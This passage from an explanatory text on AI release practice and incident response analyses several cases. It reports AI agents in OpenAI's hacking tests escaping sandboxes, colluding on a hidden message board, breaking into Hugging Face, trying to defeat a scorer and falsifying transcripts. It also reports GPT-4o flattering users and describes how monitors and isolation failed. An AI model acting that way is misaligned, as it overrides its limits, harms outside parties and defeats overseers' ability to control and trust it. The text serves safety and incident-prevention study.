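| 1 in 100 | 800 | 2,900 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 80,000 | 290,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 8 million | 29 million |

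The calculation assumes the team knows the old rate precisely from its other users. It also relies on the bell curve, and an exact calculation raises the figures for a doubling by up to a quarter. If the developer learns of only one harm in ten, the trial needs ten times as many users.

Suppose a company tries a new version on 10,000 people, and the version doubles a harm that used to affect 1 in 10,000. The company should expect two cases instead of one. Two cases are too few to justify an alarm, because the old version would produce two or more 26% of the time. If the company waits for four, it will catch the faulty version only 14% of the time. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from spring 2025, gives ChatGPT's weekly users as 500 million. In a service of that size, the same doubling would harm 50,000 more people.

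The size of a replay also limits how rare a failure it can detect, though conversations are easier to collect than trial users. With about 700,000 samples, Williams and colleagues could expect to notice a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least 3 of every 100,000 responses, assuming they would catch anything that happened ten times or more. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million.

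### Why models are harder to release safely

Unlike a failing web server, which usually returns an error code, a model that has become worse still returns fluent text, so somebody has to judge the quality of its answers. Small declines are hard to measure. If a change reduces the share of coding tasks that a model solves from 80% to 77%, detecting the decline with the same error rates as above takes about 2,300 tasks per version, or fewer if both versions attempt the same tasks.

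Some harms also take time to develop. If people become emotionally dependent on a chatbot over several months, a two-day trial will miss it even with ten million users.

A deployed assistant consists of a model, a system prompt (the company's standing instructions), tools and the software that runs them. Different teams may change each of these on their own schedule. With three recent versions of each, there are 81 possible combinations, and testers will have tried only a few. Rolling back the model does not fix a fault in the prompt. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during one model's time in service than between that model and the next, possibly because of changes to the system prompt. Comparing last month's model with this month's therefore gives weak evidence, and it is better to run both at the same time.

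Users adapt to each version, learning which requests work and bringing harder tasks to a more capable one, so old conversations are an imperfect guide to new ones. A rollback can disrupt work that people have already built around the new version.

A developer cannot roll back a model after publishing its weights (the numbers that training produced). The developer can remove the download and offer a better version, but anyone with a copy can keep using the old one. One precaution is to offer the model as an online service for some months before publishing the weights. This would reveal ordinary faults, but not what people might do after retraining the model to remove its safeguards.

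### GPT-4o becomes a flatterer

On Thursday, 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT at the time, and by Friday all users had it. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the effect. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems.

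OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several checks that the update went through before release. The update did well on automated tests, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who try out each model by hand had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, so these impressions were its only evidence against the good results, and it went ahead with the release.

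The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The trial also counted thumbs-up ratings, so people's liking for agreeable answers could distort both the training and the trial. This makes it another common-cause failure. A slower release would have exposed fewer people, but an automatic stop condition using the same ratings would probably not have halted the release.

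Afterwards, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and planned an early trial for volunteers. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and to let behavioural problems block a release, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement. Until then, it had used its deception tests mostly to track progress. The software developer Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's account to a good post-mortem of a service outage, except that the fault was in the model's personality.

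### Three overlapping bugs at Anthropic

In the GPT-4o case, the model itself had changed. A few months later, Anthropic's users received worse answers because of three bugs in the software that runs its models, according to the company's *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

The first bug began on 5 August 2025, when 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 started going to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load between servers made this far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of the model's requests went to the wrong servers. The second bug began on 25 August and occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third came from new code for choosing each word. Engineers had removed a workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem, but the workaround had also been hiding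 a deeper bug in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips.

Users had complained since early August, but Anthropic at first could not distinguish their reports from the usual complaints. It opened an investigation late in the month. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody connected them with that day's change to the servers. Anthropic rolled back the second bug on 2 September and corrected the routing on 4 September. It removed the third bug from one model on 4 September and from another on 12 September. It also rolled back the code for Sonnet 4, although its engineers could not reproduce the bug there. A great advantage of rollback is that it can work before anyone understands the fault.

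Anthropic uses canaries and benchmarks, but they missed these problems. Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so its benchmark scores barely changed. Even if every misrouted request in early August had failed completely, the average success rate would have fallen by only 0.8 percentage points. Some users were affected much more than that average suggests, because the system tended to send their follow-up messages to the same wrong server. About 30% of users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted.

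The bugs also produced different symptoms on different types of chip, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic has since developed tests that better distinguish working from broken software. It decided to run quality tests continuously on the live system and to build tools for investigating complaints without weakening users' privacy.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

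Six months later, something similar happened, this time through changes to a product. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three of these changes. The models had not changed, and developers who used them directly through Anthropic's API noticed nothing.

| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, to reduce waiting | 4 March | 7 April | Users found the agent less intelligent |
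| Deletion of old reasoning after an hour's idleness | 26 March | 10 April | A bug repeated the deletion at every turn, so the agent forgot why it had done things |
| A prompt limiting the length of messages | 16 April | 20 April | Scores on one coding test fell by 3% |

The second change got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions left idle, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most of the sessions where engineers looked for it. Many employees were also using a different build from the public one. The prompt change had gone through weeks of internal testing, but the drop appeared only when engineers removed the prompt line by line and ran a broader set of tests.

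Users again supplied the decisive evidence. One of them, Stella Laurenzo, audited 6,852 saved sessions and found that the agent had shifted towards editing code straight away instead of studying it first (InfoQ, 2026). Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the public build, and it runs a broad set of tests for each model whenever the prompt changes. It also promised gradual releases, with waiting periods, for any change that might make the agent less capable. A canary release would have been a good way to catch the idle-session bug, provided the trial lasted long enough for people to leave sessions idle and someone compared those sessions separately.

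### Choosing who goes first

A canary group is normally a random sample of users, but for dangerous abilities, companies choose who gets access first. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can find and exploit unknown security flaws. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company planned to offer the model for advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and later to more defenders. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that businesses received the model first so that they could repair weaknesses in their systems. Choosing the first users reduces the risk of misuse and gives defenders a head start, but trusted businesses are not a representative sample, so their experience is poor evidence of what the general public will do.

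For agents, the first exposure comes even earlier, when employees start using a new model inside the company. OpenAI now requires Astra-class models to pass an alignment evaluation before that stage. Later in September 2026, it cancelled the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was less honest about what it had done and more likely to act without permission. Under the practice OpenAI described in 2025, a poor result on deception would not normally have blocked a release.

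### The public as test subjects

A staged release uses some members of the public as test subjects, usually without asking them. People in a medical trial give their consent, and an ethics committee reviews the plan. OpenAI didn't announce the April 2025 update to ChatGPT's users, because it expected the change to be subtle.

OpenAI replies that tests cannot catch every problem, and that real use reveals some they miss, especially subtle ones. If so, the realistic alternative to a small trial is often a release to everyone at once, which exposes more people to the same fault. A company could also keep the old version, but then its users would go without corrections and improvements.

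This reply is convincing for faults that a rollback can end without lasting damage, such as Thai characters in an English answer, but much weaker for serious harm. By the formula above, a trial large enough to reliably detect a doubling of a harm will include about 16 harmed users if the harm has doubled, eight of them because of the new version. If the harm is suicide, a company should look for warning signs, such as dangerous answers in replayed conversations, rather than plan to count cases, and it has to stop the release before anyone acts on such an answer.

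After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI proposed running trials with volunteers. This answers the complaint about consent but makes a trial less informative, because the enthusiasts who volunteer may not use a chatbot as a lonely or distressed person would. Users' consent also doesn't cover outsiders, such as a company attacked by someone else's agent.

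## Responding to an incident and finding its causes

A rollback can end an incident before anyone understands it, but the cause may still be there when work resumes. This happened at OpenAI in July 2026. The company repaired a server that its agents had taken over, then restarted its tests. Less than a week later, agents in those tests broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI has published a detailed account of the incident, and three US government agencies issued guidance on such events in October.

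### Control incidents and near misses

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. NIST sets technical standards, the NSA is an intelligence agency, and CISA helps protect civilian computer systems. The paper uses "super intelligence" (SI) because that is now the US government's preferred term for AI.

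The agencies define a control incident as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These measures may define the scope of a task or keep people in charge of it. They may be implicit, so an action can count even if the operator never specifically forbade it. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take it. If hidden text on a web page tricks an agent into sending out a password, the agencies count the action as instructed. A control incident can happen in development, testing or use, even if it affects nobody outside the company.

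A control near miss is an event that did not result in a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". It may expose a gap in the safeguards before anyone exploits it.

A cybersecurity incident is defined by its target, a computer system or its information, and a control incident by its source, an AI system, so one event can be both. An agent that breaks into another company's server causes both kinds of incident. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment may cause only a control incident, and a criminal who steals customer records causes only a cybersecurity incident. Security staff may miss control incidents because they mostly look for intruders, and an agent using the access its operator gave it does not look like one.

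The definition's weak point is the word "significant". The agencies ask each company to set its own criteria and severity scores, and list a fuller treatment of severity as future work. Until that work is done, two companies could see the same behaviour and only one of them would count it as an incident.

### The five stages

The guidance contains ten voluntary practices in five stages. The examples in the right-hand column are illustrations.

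| Stage | What the agencies ask for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Technical controls, and an organisation and staff that are ready to respond | A switch that stops every running test of one kind |
| Detect | Monitoring for unexpected activity, with monitors that the company has validated and secured | Trial alarms to check that the monitor works and somebody answers |
| Respond | Collecting, keeping and analysing evidence; limiting and shutting down the activity | Copying a machine's memory before switching it off |
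| Recover | Verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume | Testers try to break out of the repaired sandbox |
| Report | Coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and informing the public | Telling a victim which passwords to change |

Preparation includes many of the layers of defence described in earlier sections, such as restricted access and instructions that state a task's limits. Agents should connect to the network through a monitored gateway, preferably one that allows only addresses on an approved list. Where possible, companies should discard each machine after one use so that one agent cannot leave anything behind for the next. The agencies also tell companies to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently, a much harsher assumption than engineers usually make about their own software.

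On the organisational side, the agencies ask for drills, a channel through which outsiders can report incidents, and partnerships with independent auditors. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) adds that executives should take part in decisions to pause or restart a project, after hearing about the risks. The agencies also warn against relying only on AI systems to restrain other AI systems, but Chris Painter, president of the research organisation METR, told Congress in October that leading companies relied almost entirely on AI monitors during testing because there was too much data for people to read.

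Stopping the agent can also conflict with preserving evidence. Switching off a machine stops the agent but may erase evidence, while leaving the machine on to learn more gives the agent time to do further harm. If the agent is already inside somebody else's system, stopping the agent has to come first. A company that records everything on a separate system as it happens will rarely face this choice.

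NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises a meeting of more than 400 people in May. NIST now plans to update its general guidelines on cybersecurity incidents and to clarify how developers, deployers and users should divide responsibility.

### From May to July at OpenAI

OpenAI's incident arose from testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can exploit flaws in software. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct access to the internet and got software packages from an internal server. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and collaborative and had never meant to release. A smaller share came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

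| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training get around the limits on internet access. At about this time, an internal team sees disallowed access and agents leaving messages for one another |
| 27 June | A security monitor raises an alert. Responders trace it to an ExploitGym test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After the package server breaks down, responders discover that agents have gained administrator rights on it. They take it offline |
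| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume on a rebuilt server |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a security incident |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds the link, informs Hugging Face and blocks the tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident |

The agents obtained credentials and some internal data from Hugging Face and copied four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from running commands on one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

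The events of 26 May already met the agencies' definition of a control incident, because agents had broken through a limit on their access. An agent had tried and failed to do the same on 8 May, which is closer to a near miss. The intrusion came about six weeks after the first sighting and two weeks after the alert of 27 June. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

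### The five whys

The simplest method of causal analysis is the "five whys", which comes from Toyota. Investigators ask why something happened, then why that happened, and continue until they reach a cause they can remove. The number five is only a rule of thumb. In Toyota's standard example, a machine stops because a fuse has blown, and four more questions lead to a missing filter that let metal scraps into the oil pump. Without the method, a mechanic might have replaced only the fuse.

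The result depends on the opening question. Three reasonable people could analyse the OpenAI incident and come back with three root causes:

| Opening question | Chain of answers | Apparent root cause |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the agents look for a way to cheat? | They could not pass honestly; many tasks may have been impossible; nobody had removed these | Defective tasks |
| Why could they reach Hugging Face? | They got out through the package server; it had an unknown flaw; many sandboxes depended on it | Weak isolation |
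| Why did nobody stop them? | The tests had resumed; responders thought they had fixed the problem; the leaders did not know how far the agents were cooperating | Poor communication |

There is good evidence for the first chain. The 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. But difficulty and time may explain part of this difference. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join in the longer they were allowed to work, and the hardest tasks keep them working longest. Agents might well behave the same way on a very hard but solvable task.

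Removing all 198 tasks could also cause a developer to miss a dangerous new ability, since the next model might solve a task that no current model can. The developer could instead ask someone to prove that each task has a solution, and give agents credit for correctly reporting that a task has none.

Each of the three answers is correct but incomplete, and a company runs into trouble if it fixes one and stops there. In early July, the responders worked carefully on the second chain. They blocked the flaw that agents had used to gain administrator rights, removed a shared credential from new workloads, rebuilt the server and informed its developer. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed, but just after midnight UTC on 8 July, an agent got through by another route.

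Three failed attempts would have been weak evidence that the repair worked even if they had been independent. By the calculation behind the rule of three, they are compatible with a success rate of up to 63% at the 95% confidence level. Success is even harder to rule out when an agent keeps trying new routes.

### Running a fault tree backwards

A fault tree helps explain why the repair achieved so little. Investigators put the incident at the top of the tree, where hazard analysis would put a hypothetical failure. They then work down through the branches, using logs to mark each possible cause as present, absent or unknown.

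For the intrusion at Hugging Face, an "and" gate joins three conditions: agents try to cheat by going outside their task, they find a way out, and nobody stops them in time. An "or" gate sits below the second condition, because any one way out is enough. Suppose there are three undiscovered ways out and persistent agents have an even chance of finding each. They find at least one with probability 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. Closing one way out lowers this only to 75%. If engineers leave all three open but add a monitor that stops half of all escapes, the chance of an intrusion falls to about 44%.

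The numbers are invented, but in general, repairing one input of an "or" gate leaves the others open, whereas preventing any one condition under an "and" gate blocks the outcome. Investigators should therefore also examine other branches that could cause the next incident. OpenAI's records contained such a branch, because in May agents had also misused a separate service that gave some training runs controlled access to the web.

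Fault trees are less useful for explaining decisions. An analyst can write "on-call staff let the test continue" in a box and mark it as true, but this does not explain why competent people thought continuing was right.

### Asking why each control was inadequate

Leveson's method for investigating accidents, causal analysis based on system theory (CAST), is designed to answer that question. It uses the same kind of control structure as her hazard analysis, STPA. Investigators establish what happened and which safety limits the system broke, then diagram the people, teams and programs that were supposed to enforce those limits. For each one, they ask what it was responsible for, what it did, and why that seemed sensible given the information it had. They then examine the structure as a whole, including how information moved through it and what had changed over time, and recommend improvements.

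Leveson wants investigators to ask why the controls were inadequate instead of who was to blame. "The operator made a mistake" is then where the analysis starts. Applied to OpenAI's facts, the method gives something like this:

| Control | Its job | Why it was inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Reward only acceptable solutions | Some cheating earned a reward, which made it more frequent |
| Network limits | Keep agents inside their sandboxes | They blocked direct connections, but agents could exploit shared services |
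| Monitors of the models' written reasoning | Notice plans to cheat or escape | OpenAI had used them mainly on internal coding agents, not on research runs |
| On-call staff on 27 June | Stop a dangerous test | They knew that a test was causing the activity, and a hacking test may be expected to set off security alarms |
| Leaders of the response on 5–7 July | Restart only when it was safe | They did not know of the agents' message board or see why it mattered |

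The explanation for 27 June is an inference, since OpenAI does not give the staff's reasons. If previous alarms from hacking tests had all been harmless, continuing would have been an understandable mistake. CAST is meant to expose the conditions that make such mistakes likely. A later section discusses why people discount warnings.

The last row shows what can go wrong when security work is separated from alignment work (making models pursue the goals their developers intend). To a security engineer, the events of early July were a break-in at one server, to be fixed by closing the hole and rebuilding. An alignment researcher would probably have worried more that agents in supposedly isolated runs were cooperating. Somebody at OpenAI had seen the messages in May, and responders had noticed them again on 27 June. Yet according to OpenAI, neither their existence nor their significance was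 "apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" when the server was rebuilt, so the people deciding about the restart lacked information that others in the company had.

CAST also helps investigators see one way machine learning systems differ from ordinary ones. Engineers can return a server to a known good state by rebuilding it, but rebuilding the package server did not remove what OpenAI's research model had learned. OpenAI had trained the model partly during the weeks when agents could exchange messages and reach the internet through that server. On 8 July, agents running on the model set up a new message board by different means. When OpenAI later examined one of the model's training runs, it found that attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had both become more common as training went on.

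Recovery may therefore require restoring an earlier checkpoint of the model as well as repairing the machines. It also requires a thorough search for anything agents have left behind. On 19 July, agents running on another internal model found material from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator rights. OpenAI stopped all use of the research model and its derivatives on 25 July, and four days later it found and shut down one more checkpoint from the same family.

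CAST is often criticised for producing a long list of contributing causes without ranking them, and the table above does the same. The fault tree partly addresses this. A change that would have blocked the outcome whichever route the agents took deserves priority over one that closes a single route. By that standard, the restart on 7 July matters more than any particular flaw in the server.

### The thirty-minute rule

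OpenAI announced remedies for every row of the table. It is running risky code in stronger sandboxes with two separate layers of network isolation. It is also using its own models to search for weaknesses. It has extended its monitoring of written reasoning to reinforcement learning and to tests of its leading models, and is setting thresholds for stepping in when a model misbehaves during training.

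OpenAI now pages staff at any hour for severe alerts. If the safety, security and research teams cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also building software to end a test if nobody responds.

Under the rule, a test now stops unless somebody can show that the alert is false, whereas in June the test continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. Whether this would have changed the decision of 27 June depends on what counts as a false positive. The alert was accurate, since the agents were probing the network, but a tired engineer might still dismiss it as normal for a hacking test. OpenAI needs to define a false positive as an alert about something that did not happen, so that an alert about something that seemed harmless still stops the test.

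The rule should be fast enough to limit an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, where the agents took most of a day to spread through the company's systems. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of discovering concerning activity, so a pause should follow within about an hour. OpenAI also believes that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the intrusion. But it improved those monitors after studying this incident, and a monitor of the same kind missed the worst of Anthropic's evaluation incidents.

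Suppose that a company gets ten severe alerts a week and has to pause two experiments because it cannot clear two of the alerts in time. These interruptions would put the responders under pressure to declare alerts false. Someone else should therefore re-examine a sample of the alerts they declare false, as with dismissed flags on training environments.

OpenAI is also specifying who may pause an activity, who must approve restarting it, and which specialists must take part in the response. This addresses the decision of 7 July more directly than any technical measure. Another measure that takes little effort is to keep some safeguards on. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and supporting software that OpenAI uses in its products cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. A developer could keep these instructions and software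 while removing the filters that block hacking, as long as keeping them does not lower scores on the task itself.

### Six days on site

OpenAI also let outsiders study the agents. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI risks, produced *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual runs, including the models' written reasoning.

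Of the tens of thousands of agents in the tests, roughly 1,200 found and used the board, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. Some took risks with their own tasks to gather information for the group.

The investigators disagreed with OpenAI about why the agents attacked another company. OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, but METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to produce the answers the tasks required. They believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, and they wanted to get around that check. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not implemented any such check.

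The disagreement affects the remedy. Keeping solutions off the internet would help if the agents were looking for solutions, but would make little difference if they were trying to understand the scorer.

The investigation left out much of what a CAST analysis would examine. OpenAI set the period under study, from 26 June to 13 July, and the investigators concentrated on the last week. The scope excluded the events in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, OpenAI's investigation and its planned remedies. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. They could explain what the agents did but not why the company let the tests resume.

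The investigators also had too little time to read all 70,000 messages. At one a minute, that would take nearly 1,200 hours, and three people working eight hours a day for six days have 144. So they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data also lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity. The return visits helped because OpenAI supplied a fuller set of transcripts and the investigators could correct an early misunderstanding about who had organised the work.

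### How independent the investigators were

METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 for the analysis. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations from the models' reasoning to thirty. OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone. According to the report, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

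METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and its researchers knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. They say this influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their substantive claims.

According to Johnson, critics also argue that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a small group of little-known organisations such as METR and Redwood, and ask why they don't use established cybersecurity firms. OpenAI did hire one, CrowdStrike, which helped validate its key findings. But CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI's lawyers, and a paid contractor is not obviously more independent than an unpaid researcher. Security firms also have less experience working out why a model behaved as it did. The critics are right that the same few people should not examine every incident, but replacing them would not solve the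 main problem, which is that the company under investigation decides what investigators may study and publish.

Under international rules, the sole purpose of an air accident investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air accidents. It is separate from the aviation regulator, so it can criticise the regulator.

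| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | The NTSB after an air accident |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the investigation | OpenAI invited them | The law requires it |
| Who sets the scope | OpenAI set the dates and agreed the terms | The NTSB |
| Access to evidence | Whatever OpenAI agreed to share | The NTSB can examine wreckage and records, and issue subpoenas |
| The company's role | Commented on drafts and could remove non-public information | Supplies experts and may propose findings, but does not write the analysis |
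| Time to publication | About six weeks after the intrusion | Usually a year or more for the final report |

The NTSB also has some conflicts of interest, because it relies on engineers from the manufacturer, who know the aircraft best and may have the most to lose. As a safeguard, these engineers help establish the facts, while NTSB staff write the analysis and the board decides the probable cause. US law also keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, which makes it somewhat easier for companies to cooperate.

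An AI investigation could not just copy the timetable of an air investigation, because after a year the model and most of the software around it may be out of use. Air investigators partly solve this problem by publishing a preliminary report within about a month, with facts but little analysis, and by issuing urgent recommendations when necessary. METR's report shows that a few outsiders can learn a great deal in six weeks when the company cooperates. It is weaker evidence of what they would learn from an uncooperative company.

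### Logs that agents cannot alter

Every method of causal analysis depends on records, and in this incident the agents tried to falsify theirs to hide their cheating from the automatic scorer. OpenAI found little sign that they meant to deceive human reviewers, and reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. METR, however, found that agents had successfully falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Both findings can be true if the graders and monitors used different records from those the investigators received. Either way, anyone who relied on the transcripts alone would sometimes have been wrong about what an agent did.

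The main defence is to keep the recorder out of the agent's reach. The agent may be able to interfere with a recording program that runs inside the sandbox, but the host machine and the network gateway can keep separate records of which programs ran and which connections they made. If the transcript lists a harmless command and the gateway recorded a connection to another company, investigators can start with that mismatch. The records must not all depend on one administrator account, because an agent that takes over the account could change them all.

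Engineers can also make tampering visible. Let eᵢ be the i-th entry in a log, and let H be a function that turns any text into a short fingerprint. The logging program stores

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

with each entry. Changing an old entry changes its fingerprint and every later one, so the alteration shows up when somebody recomputes the chain. An intruder who controls the logging program could recompute the whole chain and hide the change, so a machine outside its control has to keep copies of recent fingerprints. The method cannot reveal that an entry was false when the program first wrote it.

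Records also have to last long enough. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 over Oregon. The crew landed safely, but nobody stopped the cockpit voice recorder, which kept only the last two hours and so recorded over the emergency. AI companies need to keep records for much longer. When OpenAI made the link to Hugging Face on 20 July, the first sighting was 55 days old, and the first file that agents are known to have written to the package server was 91 days old. If the logs had expired after 30 days, investigators could have studied the alert of 27 June but not how the behaviour began. One of Anthropic's incidents dated from January and came to light only in September, so even keeping logs for six months would not have been enough.

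A trained model is itself evidence, because researchers can return it to the moment before a bad decision, change one detail and run it repeatedly, which air investigators cannot do with a pilot. To do this, they need the exact checkpoint, the instructions, the tools and the tools' responses. OpenAI moved the research model's checkpoints to restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations. This keeps a dangerous model out of use while preserving the evidence.

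## Reporting incidents and near misses

Records and investigations help the company that had the incident, but other companies can avoid the same mistake only if someone tells them about it, preferably after a near miss, before the mistake causes harm.

A crash exposed American aviation's lack of a system for sharing reports of near misses between airlines. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. NASA's *CALLBACK* (2026) recounts that six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots but had no channel for telling pilots at other airlines.

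### Fifty years of reports to NASA

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 and accepts reports from anyone involved in aviation. It received about 400 reports a month in its early days and now generally receives more than 10,000. In February 2026 it received 8,846. Pilots sent 69% of them, flight attendants 15%, and controllers, mechanics, dispatchers and others the rest.

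NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, helps fund. A pilot who has flown at the wrong altitude may have broken a rule and would hesitate to tell the FAA, which, unlike NASA, can suspend a pilot's licence. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency expected more people to report if NASA received the reports and kept them anonymous. The FAA has promised not to ask for the reports, and it knows of no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

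NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how staff process a report:

1. The report arrives online or by post. A strip at the top carries the reporter's name and address, and NASA stamps it with the date.
2. Two analysts with experience as pilots, controllers or mechanics screen the report within five working days. They group reports about the same event and decide which ones need a full analysis.
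3. If the report describes a hazard that someone should deal with, they issue an alert.
4. An analyst may phone the reporter to clear up details.
5. NASA removes everything that could identify the people involved. It returns the strip to the reporter as proof of filing and keeps no copy.
6. The fully analysed reports go into a public database, and NASA destroys the originals.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) cannot order anyone to fix a problem. It sends alerts to those who can fix it, such as an airport, a manufacturer or an FAA office. It also raises some alerts in a monthly call with the FAA. After one notice in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted "X" on a closed area of pavement and move it closer to the runway, so that pilots would not mistake the area for a taxiway. In February 2026 ASRS issued 36 alerts, about one for every 250 reports it received.

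The returned strip can protect a pilot from a penalty. If the FAA learns of the violation from another source, it may still make a finding against the pilot, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the licence if four conditions hold: the violation was inadvertent; it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence; the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years; and the pilot filed the report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached.

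### What near misses add

After an accident, investigators often have to infer the cause from incomplete facts, and survivors may fear the consequences of admitting a mistake. NASA's *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* points out that less serious incidents happen far more often and that the crew survives to explain them.

Operators can detect an increase in near misses much sooner than an increase in accidents because near misses are more common. By the formula for staged releases in an earlier section, detecting a doubling of some harm takes about as long as eight cases would normally take to occur. An operator that has one accident a year would therefore need about eight years to detect a doubling in accidents. If it also has 300 near misses a year and records them all, it can detect a doubling in near misses in about ten days.

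Near-miss counts are a reliable guide to accident risk only if near misses and accidents rise and fall together. The accident rate is the rate of near misses multiplied by the chance that such an event turns into an accident, and that chance can change on its own. Suppose agents escape from a sandbox equally often before and after an upgrade, but the new model is much better at breaking into the systems it finds outside. The number of escapes would stay the same, but each one would be more likely to cause an accident.

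A count of reports is also not a rate. The expected number of reports is

E × r × q,

where E is the amount of activity, r the number of near misses per unit of activity, and q the share of them that someone reports. ASRS received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020. Flying had not suddenly become 39% safer. The pandemic had grounded much of the fleet, so E had fallen. Similarly, if an AI company doubles its agent runs and installs a monitor that raises q from 10% to 40%, its reports will increase eightfold even if its agents behave exactly as before. A regulator that punished high counts would punish the companies that look hardest.

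The share of events that get reported, q, can be low. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived reporting-system function, reporting barriers, and formal near-miss reporting*, surveyed 2,200 operating-room nurses at one Chinese hospital. Of the 1,551 who had seen a near miss in the past year, only 30.8% had formally reported one. If many of these nurses saw several near misses and reported only one, the share of near misses reported must have been lower still. Nurses who thought well of the reporting system, for instance as easy to use, were more likely to report, although the survey cannot show which came first. *Near Miss Reporting and Organizational Learning in Health Care* adds that fear and workload suppress reports of near misses more than reports of actual harm, which distorts any comparison between the two.

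A company can estimate how many near misses go unrecorded if it has two separate sources. Suppose monitors find 60 near misses, staff report 40, and 12 are on both lists. The monitors caught 12 of the staff's 40, or 30%. If they catch 30% of all near misses, the total is about 200, and about 112 are on neither list. The true total is probably higher, because conspicuous events tend to appear on both lists.

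For these reasons, the FAA advises against using ASRS reports to measure trends. It also notes that most of the reports are unverified. They are still very good for finding hazards, because a single credible report can show that a hazard exists.

### Heinrich's triangle

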